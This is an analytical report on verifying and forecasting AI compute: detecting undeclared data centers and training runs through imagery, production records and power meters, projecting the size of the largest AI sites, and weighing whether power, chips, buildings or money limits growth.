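Even a good detection method gives many false alarms when its target is rare. In a 2023 survey, Pilz and Heim estimated with 70% confidence that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. They put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. They thought the count above 10 MW was probably too low because it left out some corporate and Chinese facilities. Companies have built many more data centers of that size since the survey.

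Suppose five of these facilities are undeclared AI sites and the rest are harmless, and a test flags 95% of undeclared AI sites and 5% of other data centers. The table shows the expected results of testing all the facilities.

| Data centers tested | AI sites flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | 4.75 | 17 | 22% |
| 1,325 | 4.75 | 66 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 4.75 | 500 | 0.9% |
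| 30,000 | 4.75 | 1,500 | 0.3% |

The test is equally accurate in every row, but the chance that a flagged building is an undeclared AI site falls from about one in five to one in 300. The last two rows are optimistic, because an image test is unlikely to find 95% of the smallest sites. The example also assumes that the analyst has a complete list of data centers. An analyst who started with all large buildings would also have to rule out many warehouses and factories.

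A second test helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the analyst checks the flagged sites in the second row against electricity records, with the same 95% and 5% rates. This would leave 4.5 real sites and 3.3 false alarms on average, so more than half of the sites still flagged would be real. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent, but both tests could easily flag a refrigerated warehouse by mistake, because it has a lot of cooling equipment and a steady demand for electricity.

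An analyst could reasonably use such a list to decide which sites to photograph at higher resolution or ask about, but it would be a poor basis for accusing another state. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed therefore include challenge inspections, which let one side demand access to a site it suspects. Even a 7% chance of finding a large undeclared AI site may justify an inspection, provided the agreement allows enough inspections and the host doesn't treat each request as an insult.

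### How much compute could be missing

Production records can limit the total amount of undeclared compute without locating any of it:

Maximum undeclared compute = compute produced − compute that inspectors have confirmed − compute that owners have verifiably scrapped

Koopmanschap and Barten start with the 4.5 million H100e, out of 20.2 million, that Epoch AI hadn't traced to a named company. They expect that investigators could trace much of this capacity, leaving on the order of a million H100e, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

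This bound is loose. A million H100e is about as much as the whole Abilene campus will hold, and would be enough for nearly 20 clusters at Aguirre's threshold of 50,500. Investigators would have to account for 99.75% of the 20.2 million to rule out even one such cluster. In a proposal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that two cooperating countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100e, or six clusters. If that percentage stayed the same, the untracked amount would grow with the world's stock.

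The bound also assumes that investigators know where the traced chips are. Epoch AI traced chips to the companies that bought them, not to specific buildings. Smugglers may have bought theirs through a company whose purchases look legitimate. Until inspectors count a company's chips, its purchases show only how many it should be able to present for inspection.

Production records and images work better together. A million H100e at one site would need about 850 MW at Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, and a site that large would be very hard to overlook. Splitting the same amount into sites of 10,000 H100e would require 100 buildings, each with its own staff and electricity supply, and any of the people involved could become a whistleblower. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip went to a monitored site, investigators would have to search for hidden compute only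 once, when the agreement began.

An agreement can deter cheating without making it impossible. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, borrows a model from cryptography in which the cheater wants to avoid getting caught. Deterrence then depends on the chance of detection multiplied by how much the cheater would lose if discovered. A 20% chance of discovery each year becomes a 49% chance over three years. That might deter a state that expected a modest advantage from cheating, but it might not deter one that expected a decisive advantage. Scher and Thiergart assume that some states would spend billions of dollars on a violation.

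### What the declared chips are doing

A state can declare every chip correctly and still break an agreement. For example, it might say that a site is used only to answer users' questions, but train a prohibited model there. Capacity estimates can't reveal this, because many chips can be used for both. A power meter might reveal it if it takes readings often enough.

During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, using less power while they communicate. The cycle repeats about once a second, and the power use of the whole data center rises and falls with it. The power use of chips used to answer users' questions also varies, but normally without a steady rhythm, because the requests keep changing.

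Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested in October whether a meter on a data center's power supply could detect this rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they used a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. The method divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how much every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the others. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

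Score = (total prominence along the path − total frequency steps between frames) ÷ number of frames

Prominence is the natural logarithm of a frequency's power divided by the median for that frame. Each step is one sixteenth of a cycle per second. The path can follow a slowly drifting rhythm with little penalty, so such a rhythm scores much better than random fluctuations, which force the path to keep jumping. In one example without a large training run, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

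All the recordings were simulated. In each, one large job, either training or answering users, had 90% of the peak AI power, and several small training jobs shared the rest. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of recordings, the tracker detected every training run when the rhythm was fairly stable and 96% when it drifted most. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 59% when it drifted slightly.

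The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% when each reading covered a full second. Annual energy reports are therefore too coarse for this purpose. The verifier would also have to own the meter and protect it from tampering, so the method suits known sites whose operators have agreed to monitoring.

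A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% per period, an honest site would set off the alarm about three times a day. Epoch AI's 96 sites, if all honest, would together set it off nearly 280 times a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the scores over a whole day, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site. In their simulation, 3 of 2,000 honest sites triggered this daily alarm.

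They also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training, and the tracker usually still detected the run. The most effective disguise hid 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the day-long test still detected 87% of the runs that used it. In a small experiment on a model with only 30 million parameters, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% more compute. The increase could be quite different for a modern model.

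The main weakness is the lack of real data. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to build the model of chips serving users themselves and haven't checked it against a real data center. Legitimate work may also set off the alarm, for example when a company runs a large batch of identical evaluations that repeat similar steps every second. The method also assumes that nothing between the chips and the meter evens out the load, but data centers may install equipment that does this to protect the grid.

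A detected rhythm doesn't show how large the training run is. If an agreement allows small training jobs, as most of the proposals would, the meter may pick up a permitted one. Inspectors would then have to find out which chips were running the job and for how long, by checking the operator's logs or repeating part of the work on computers that both sides trust.

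## Forecasting the size of the largest sites

An analyst can forecast how large the biggest AI data centers will become by extrapolating past growth or by adding up the sites that companies are already building. Extrapolation can reach 2030, but it assumes that growth will continue at the same rate. Adding up current sites relies on real construction but leaves out projects that haven't broken ground.

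### How fast the leading sites have grown

Pilz and colleagues fitted exponential trends to the 57 AI supercomputers in their dataset that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Power needs and hardware cost both roughly doubled every year.

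Epoch AI's 2026 studies cover only the largest single site at each date. In June, Epoch AI found that the largest site's compute had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September, it found that the largest site's IT power had doubled every ten months.

| Measure | Period | Sample | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2019 to March 2025 | Top-ten systems | 2.5× | 9 months |
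| Total facility power | 2019 to March 2025 | Top-ten systems | 2.0× | About a year |
| Hardware cost | 2019 to March 2025 | Top-ten systems | 1.9× | About a year |
| 8-bit compute | August 2024 to May 2026 | Record sites | 3.3× | 7 months |
| IT power | August 2024 to June 2026 | Record sites | 2.3× | 10 months |

Much of the gap in compute growth comes from who owned the machines and which number format the researchers used. In the older dataset, the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and those of governments and universities by 1.9. When Pilz and colleagues count only company systems and measure 8-bit arithmetic, they get 3.2, almost the same as Epoch AI's 3.3.

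The periods also differ. In 2019 and 2020 the leading system was Summit, a US government supercomputer that needed 13 MW. Epoch AI's series starts when the investment boom that followed ChatGPT began to produce finished data centers, so it leaves out the earlier, slower years.

A series of record-setting sites has its own bias, because a site is more likely to enter it if the analyst has overestimated its size. The series also has few data points. The power trend uses six records, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. To see how much estimation errors could matter, Epoch AI randomly changed the sizes and dates and refitted the trends. Most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3x and 5.1x a year for compute and between 1.5x and 2.9x a year for power. The doubling time for compute could therefore be from five to ten months.

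Even estimates of past records can change. In June, Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as the record holder for May 2026, with 760,000 H100e. In November, Prometheus wasn't among the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database, although the fifth-largest had only 637,000 H100e, so Epoch AI had apparently reduced its estimate for Prometheus.

### The extrapolation to 2030

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends from xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips, needed 300 MW of power, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. Its 16-bit performance would equal that of 20 million H100s, roughly the computing capacity of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

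Pilz and colleagues call this method simple and its results rough, and they doubt that a company could secure 9 GW in one place. The figures also seem to include only five years of growth, although June 2030 is five and a quarter years after March 2025. Adding the remaining three months would raise 9 GW to 10 or 11 GW.

The choice of growth rate matters much more. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had 278 MW of IT power in February 2025. If that power doubled every year, the leading site would have about 11 GW in June 2030. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.3x a year, it would have about 24 GW.

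### Testing the 2025 trend

Twenty months of new data make it possible to check the older trend. From March 2025 to November 2026, it implies:

300 MW × 2^(20/12) ≈ 950 MW

200,000 H100e × 2^(20/9) ≈ 930,000 H100e

In November 2026, Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the largest site by power, with 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 as the largest by compute, with 1,112,000 H100e. New Carlisle's figure is IT power, but the power forecast started from 300 MW of total facility power. Pilz and colleagues had calculated the 300 MW by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.03 for other computing equipment and by 1.10 for cooling and power losses. Comparing the forecast directly with New Carlisle's figure would make it seem only 8% too low. Starting the forecast from Epoch AI's 278 MW of IT power avoids the mismatch.

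| Measure | Early 2025 | Trend for November 2026 | Recorded in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 278 MW | 880 MW | 1,037 MW (New Carlisle) |
| Compute | 200,000 H100e | 930,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e (Colossus 2) |
| Chips | 200,000 | 440,000 | About 440,000 (Colossus 2), over a million (New Carlisle) |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $20 billion | About $27 billion (New Carlisle) |

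The largest sites had 17% more power and 19% more compute than the trend implied, which put them less than three months ahead of it. Both differences are well within the usual error of a site estimate.

The forecast also needs a small correction for number format, because it uses 16-bit performance and the recorded figure uses 8-bit. Nvidia's H100 and its successors in Colossus 2 are all about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so the site has nearly the same number of H100 equivalents in both formats, and only the growth rate changes. At the 8-bit growth rate for all owners, the forecast rises to 980,000 H100e. At the 8-bit rate for companies alone, it is 1.37 million, which is more than any site had.

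Epoch AI then raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW, which put the site about six months ahead of the original trend and slightly above even the forecast for companies alone. This revision to a single site changed which growth rate looked best.

Forecasts of chip counts are not very useful unless the analyst also knows the type of chip. The chip forecast was almost exactly right for Colossus 2, but New Carlisle has well over a million of Amazon's weaker Trainium2 chips. New Carlisle has less compute than Colossus 2, yet an analyst who saw only its chip count might conclude that the industry was years ahead of the forecast.

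The cost comparison is the roughest of the four. The recorded figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, regardless of the type of chip. Pilz and colleagues think their own cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three.

### From a construction site to a dated capacity

The second method forecasts one building at a time. Permits or the design of a finished neighboring building suggest how much power a new building will have, and satellite images show how far construction has progressed. The analyst then adds the usual time for the remaining work. By default, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones the start date until it sees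 that equipment.

Evidence for forecasts quickly becomes sparse, as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin shows. On May 15, 2026, Epoch AI recorded that the shell of Building 2 was almost complete. The default lag would have put its opening in mid-October at the earliest. Epoch AI's June list instead allowed about nine months and projected that the site would double to 890,000 H100e in February 2027. That date is likely to be off by a few months, but there is little doubt that the building will exist.

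Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects that the site will grow from 369 MW and 446,000 H100e in July 2026 to 2,263 MW and 4.5 million H100e in the second quarter of 2028, although Buildings 3 to 11 were only graded earth in May. If Building 2 matches Building 1, those nine buildings would have to provide about two thirds of the power and 80% of the compute. They would also need about 2,400 H100e per megawatt, twice as much as Colossus 2, so the projection depends on a new generation of chips as well as on construction.

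The records reach only two to three years ahead because Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. In November 2025, Epoch AI found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of total facility power. Construction therefore hasn't started on some sites that will open in 2029, and a fast builder could still start a site in 2027 and finish it in 2028. The total capacity of known projects will tend to level off toward the end of the period even if the industry isn't slowing down.

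### What the pipeline implied for 2027 and 2028

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several very large projects would open within a few months of each other. The table's last column extends the seven-month doubling to the same dates.

| Site | Projected date | Projected compute | Compute on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
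| Goodnight, Texas | October 2027 | 2.0 million H100e | 3.9 million H100e |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | November 2027 | 3.5 million H100e | 4.5 million H100e |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | January 2028 | 3.7 million H100e | 5.2 million H100e |

Epoch AI described this as a return to the trend, because Cedar Rapids and Hyperion were near the bottom of its 90% prediction interval. The return now looks doubtful because in October Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids to 2.25 million H100e, half the trend value for November 2027.

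The power figures also suggest that growth will slow. Epoch AI's September projections put Colossus 2 at 1,531 MW of IT power in February 2027, roughly on trend. The next three records would be Hyperion with 1,676 MW in January 2028, New Carlisle with 1,925 MW in March and Fairwater Wisconsin with 2,263 MW in May. Each is about half of what the trend predicts. When Epoch AI let the growth rate change partway through, the best fit was 2.3x a year for the past and 1.5x a year for the projected sites.

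Epoch AI rightly considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, because there are only five projected records and the method misses sites that companies haven't started. The older, slower trend also fits the projections fairly well. If the leading site's IT power doubled every year from February 2025, it would reach about 2,600 MW in May 2028, compared with the 2,263 MW projected for Fairwater. The apparent slowdown after the boom may be a return to the growth rate of 2019 to 2025.

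### How an earlier pipeline forecast turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five sites would reach 1 GW of total facility power. The outcomes below use its later estimates of IT power, multiplied by its default peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4.

| Site | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Still below 1 GW in November |
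| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Still below 1 GW in November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Between September and early November 2026 |

Three sites were roughly two to four months late, and the other two were still overdue. Lower size estimates may partly explain the misses, especially at Prometheus. The forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026 was much more accurate. It looked too high until Epoch AI's latest revision raised the estimate for the site to 1,475,000.

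The pipeline forecast was thus too optimistic about dates, while the trend from March 2025 was slightly too low. The sample is small, but the direction of the pipeline's error makes sense. A forecaster who relies on permits and company timelines adopts the companies' optimism, and more things can delay a construction project than speed it up.

Projects further from completion can slip faster. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027. By July 2026, the expected date had moved to the second quarter of 2028, a delay of about as many months as had passed between the two estimates.

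### Pauses and accelerated schedules

Fairwater Wisconsin is also the best-documented case of a company stopping and restarting construction. In January 2025, Microsoft paused early work on the second phase. According to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*, the company wanted to evaluate the project's scope and "recent changes in technology" that might affect its design. ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* reports that the pause covered two of the site's areas, while work on the first phase continued in a third.

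Crews later resumed preliminary work, then stopped again on a 900-acre part of the campus, according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again*. Microsoft then committed another $4 billion over three years, according to Global Construction Review's *Microsoft green lights second phase of “world’s most powerful AI” data centre*. In early 2026 it got approval for 15 more buildings, as The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports. By May, new grading for nine buildings had replaced the grading for the original design.

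In early 2025, an analyst would have done better to keep the project in the forecast with a lower probability and a wide range of dates. Deleting the second phase would have removed most of what Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) now ranks as the largest planned site. A forecast that kept the original plan would have had the wrong buildings and probably the wrong date.

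Claims of early completion need similar care because the schedule may have changed. w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) relays Microsoft's June 2026 announcement that the first Fairwater data center was fully operational. But a spokesperson had told ENR in early 2025 that the first phase was on track to operate in 2025, so the building was early only compared with a later schedule.

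Builders may still be getting faster in general. SynMax reports that the median construction time, counted only from when construction begins, is now five months shorter than older forecasting models assume, and that large projects no longer take systematically longer than small ones. But Epoch AI's predictions for 2026 were already too early, so moving them all five months earlier would have made them worse.

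### Requests for power that nobody will use

Grid requests reveal planned sites earlier than satellite images do, because a developer has to ask for a connection long before it starts building, but they are much less reliable. A developer that wants one 500 MW site may apply to three utilities and build wherever it gets power first. The utilities' forecasts then show a total of 1,500 MW, though only 500 MW will be built. Other developers apply without a customer, hoping to sell the land once a utility has promised it electricity.

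Announcements have the same problem. According to SynMax, almost 600 projects, totaling more than 30 GW, were announced as opening in 2026. The 96 AI sites in Epoch AI's database had 19.6 GW of total facility power in November, including everything built in earlier years. SynMax's figure also covers ordinary data centers, but 30 GW would still have been an implausible amount to finish in one year.

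Duplicate applications distort estimates of the largest site's size less than exaggerated ones do. Three applications for one 500 MW project count it three times in the total but don't change the maximum. A single speculative application for 5 GW can set a false maximum, and the largest of several hundred proposals is more likely than most to be exaggerated. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 campuses above 100 MW announced since 2021 and compares their progress with the original plans. The largest proposals are multi-gigawatt AI campuses whose developers intend to generate their own power off the grid, so a utility's queue may not include them.

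Utilities and regulators are trying to make speculation more expensive with large-load tariffs, which are special terms for very big customers. These may include deposits, long contracts or minimum payments for power that the customer reserves but doesn't use. A developer with a real tenant can accept such terms, but one with three duplicate applications would have to pay three times. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that these tariffs are taking shape, although public opposition to data centers, changing state policies and the way utilities earn their profits complicate them.

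These tariffs should also make grid records more useful to forecasters, because a request backed by a large deposit is better evidence than a free one. The totals may be briefly misleading, though, because a queue can shrink as speculators leave even if construction is speeding up.

### The largest site and the largest training run

People often want to know the size of a company's largest site so they can estimate how large a model the company can train. That estimate can be too high or too low.

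A site may be used for many jobs at once. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, so its capacity may be split among developers. Even a site's only user runs experiments and serves customers there. Pilz and colleagues estimated the performance that the largest training runs needed by dividing their total operations by their duration and assuming that chips reach 40% of their peak speed. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company systems consistently had about ten times that performance.

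A training run can also use several sites. Pilz and colleagues write that Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reportedly did so. In June 2026, Epoch AI still considered linking campuses into one cluster uncommon and thought that companies had demonstrated it only below the largest scale. But companies are clearly preparing for it. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* presents Fairwater as a blueprint for distributed supercomputing. Fairwater's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites together have about 1.2 million H100e, more than Colossus 2 had before Epoch AI's latest revision.

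Rankings depend on whether the analyst counts linked campuses together. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compares two lists from the start of 2026. SemiAnalysis put Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus in the top two places and New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI's list of single sites had New Carlisle reaching 1 GW first. The underlying data may differ less than the rankings do. In Epoch AI's figures for January 2026, Google's three sites in and around Columbus had a combined 692 MW of IT power, and New Carlisle had 626 MW.

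How much the size of the largest site matters depends on how large training runs become. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run in two years' time could use 2.5 million H100e. Neither Goodnight nor Cedar Rapids is projected to have that much by then, so a company would probably have to link sites. If training runs still needed only a tenth of the largest system, one would fit easily into a single campus. A forecast of the largest site can't show how large training runs will be. For a company with good connections between its campuses, their total capacity is more informative than the size of the largest one.

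## Which input would limit growth

To bring more AI chips into operation, a company needs the chips, electricity, finished buildings and the money to pay for them. The binding input is the one whose shortage limits growth at a given time. Growth can continue at its recent rate only if none of the four falls too far behind, so a forecaster needs some idea of which is closest to running short.

### The smallest of four inputs

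A simple model converts each input into the IT power it could support and takes the smallest figure:

Deployable capacity = min(power, chips, buildings, money)

The table applies this to an imaginary company that wants to expand within a year.

| Input | What the company has | Calculation | IT power supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A 1.2 GW grid connection | 1.2 GW ÷ peak PUE of 1.2 | 1.00 GW |
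| Chips | 400,000 GB200-generation chips | 400,000 × 2,090 W | 0.84 GW |
| Buildings | Finished halls | Design capacity | 0.90 GW |
| Money | $40 billion | $40 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW | 1.05 GW |

The company can deploy 0.84 GW, limited by its chip supply. If it got 100,000 more chips, a 25% increase, its buildings would limit it to 0.90 GW, only about 8% more capacity. Another $10 billion would add no capacity unless the company could use it to get chips sooner.

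Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. A gigawatt of total facility power typically costs about $30 billion. In 2025 Epoch AI's estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of *server* power. Dividing that by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the estimate has hardly changed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to The Information.

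An analyst should count only the costs that the company has not yet paid. If the imaginary company has already paid for its halls, it can spend all of its $40 billion on servers and networks, which would buy 1.54 GW of them.

The model is too strict because companies can partly replace one input with another. They can spend money on gas turbines or on space in somebody else's data center. A company short of power can also choose more efficient chips. At the densities Epoch AI estimates, 100 MW supports about 140,000 H100e with the Google chips at Lake Mariner, but only 79,000 with the Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle.

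### Signs of a shortage at a site

Each kind of shortage can leave traces at a data center, but every trace has other possible causes.

| Scarce input | Possible sign | Other explanations | Useful further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Finished halls beside an unfinished substation; turbines carrying the main load | The chips are late too; the owner prefers its own power plant | The utility's connection date; turbine running hours |
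| Chips | A live substation, but cold cooling equipment | Testing; a light load; no tenant yet; waiting for a newer chip | Thermal images over several months; delivery reports |
| Buildings | A live substation beside half-built halls | The builder chose to install the power supply first | Construction schedules; leases on other halls |
| Money | Construction stops and the equipment leaves | A redesign; a permit dispute; a lost customer | Loan documents; securities filings |

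A finished hall that isn't operating is the most ambiguous case, because it could lack either power or chips. The state of the substation helps show which. At Microsoft's SAT14 site in San Antonio, two halls had their chillers while the substation was still unfinished, so power was probably the constraint. At Abilene, the substation was live but six buildings weren't yet operating. This is weak evidence of a building shortage, since builders often finish substations early.

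A halt in construction is just as easy to misread. Microsoft expanded its Fairwater Wisconsin project after a pause that could have looked like a shortage of money or customers.

The worst power shortages may not show up in satellite images, because a developer that can't get a grid connection usually won't start building, and Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has begun. The images will therefore tend to understate power shortages compared with shortages of chips or buildings. Grid connection queues include the missing projects, but mixed with speculative ones.

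Comparing chip sales with the stock of chips that are sold but not yet running could show which input limits the industry as a whole. If the stock grows faster than sales, power or buildings are probably holding companies back, and if it shrinks, chips are probably scarce. Epoch AI estimates this stock by assuming an installation time, so its figures can't show whether installation is slowing. The test would need an official count of operating chips.

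### Electricity

The November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, attributes limits on data center growth to slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, according to Asianet Newsable. It also finds that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Such plans include duplicate and speculative requests, so this finding is weaker evidence of a grid shortage than it seems.

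The IEA still expects data centers' electricity use to double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI responsible for three quarters of the increase. AI would then draw an extra 43 GW on average. If sites use 60–80% of their capacity, supplying that would take 54 to 71 GW of new facility power, so the IEA's outlook is compatible with a very large expansion.

Colossus 2 shows how a company can get around a slow grid with its own gas plant. SpaceXAI could have wanted the plant for other reasons, but its reliance on temporary turbines suggests it was in a hurry. The site became the largest in the world by compute, so the shortage of grid power had less effect on its size than on how the company built it and how much it polluted.

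While some of the turbines were apparently idle, chips or data halls were more likely than power to be limiting growth. The presence of turbines therefore doesn't show that power was the limit throughout.

The cost of idle servers explains much of this behavior. If servers lose their value evenly over five years, a gigawatt of them loses about $430 million in value each month it waits for electricity. Fines are small in comparison. DataOne was fined $1.07 million for its unpermitted generators at Vineland, while the site's first 50 MW would cost about $1.9 billion at Epoch AI's rate.

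Power probably already limits many ordinary projects, but the richest AI companies have so far found ways to pay for it. Not every developer can do the same, because turbine factories can fill only a limited number of orders and regulators may refuse permits.

### Chips and memory

Huawei's chip production is the clearest evidence that an input can limit growth. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. American export controls restrict China's access to it, and Chinese factories are only beginning to produce it in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million H100e from Nvidia.

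Huawei's choice of memory shows how scarce HBM is:

- About 750,000 of the chips use slower memory that is easier to get.
- About 430,000 use HBM from a foreign stockpile or from earlier smuggling.
- About 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.
- About 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

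More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will help Huawei less over time. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Nvidia's total output is therefore nearly 200 times what Huawei can produce with domestic memory. By 2028 the memory gap should narrow to a factor of 11, while the gap in compute per gigabyte widens to a factor of 9. Huawei's main constraint would then be shifting from memory to the chips themselves. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

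The evidence for the memory limit comes from factory output, product designs and trade. Satellite images could hardly have revealed that limit. At Horinger, for example, Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of the rack space is empty, which would fit a chip shortage but also ordinary vacancies in a new district.

Memory may be tight outside China as well. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory in its flagship chip for next year because of rising costs and limited supply. Customers would get less memory per chip but could still receive a very large number of chips.

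### Money

AI companies are now planning projects that cost far more than they earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic financed one. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt for the project.

About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, has agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this protection at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part.

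The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1,428 MW of IT power. Developers build them, and the cloud company Fluidstack rents them for Anthropic. Google provides support if Fluidstack can't pay.

| Site | IT power | Debt | Debt per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 billion |
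| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 billion |
| **Total** | **1,428 MW** | **$15.18 billion** | **$10.6 billion** |

These figures provide a check on Epoch AI's cost model. The average of $10.6 billion per gigawatt is a little below the model's $12 billion for construction, as expected if developers also put in their own money. At $26 billion per gigawatt, the chip loan would pay for 1.33 GW of servers and networks, enough to fill 93% of the five sites' capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction of a 400 MW data center in the United States at about $4 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $6 billion in China.

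Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the compute of leading AI companies. The Anthropic case supports this for a company whose revenue was growing very quickly and whose suppliers were willing to share the risk. Projects that failed to find lenders wouldn't appear in such a study. The lenders' protection also depends on Broadcom and Google, and a downturn that made Anthropic stop paying would probably hurt their AI business too.

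Cash is getting tighter at the largest chip owners. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing by 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. On these trends, Oracle had already passed that point by June, but Microsoft wouldn't reach it until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had fallen to $1.2 billion over twelve months, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

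Crossing that line doesn't stop construction, because the companies are profitable and can borrow. FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases. But if both trends continued, the five companies would have to fund 28% of their capital spending from savings or investors one year after crossing, and 48% after two years.

Unlike Epoch AI, The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck, in its introduction to a discussion with executives from three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both views could be right, because lenders usually charge a small company with few customers much more than they charge Microsoft.

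Financial risk can also slow growth before money runs out. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. In April, Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because the company had bought too little. A company that buys too much loses money on idle chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will respond by waiting to see the returns from one project before paying for a larger one.

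A rough calculation for 2026 suggests that chips and money are fairly well matched. In July, investment analysts expected about $730 billion of AI capital spending, enough for 19 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips. Those chips would need about 12 GW if each used as much power as a GB200-generation chip, or 20 GW at Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power. Some of the money will go to other companies' chips, so the calculation can't establish which input would limit growth. It does suggest that growth couldn't speed up much without more of both.

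### How fixed is compute in the short run?

Several forecasts describe AI systems taking over AI research. Better systems would then do better research, which would produce still better systems. If this happened without new hardware, it would be a software-only intelligence explosion.

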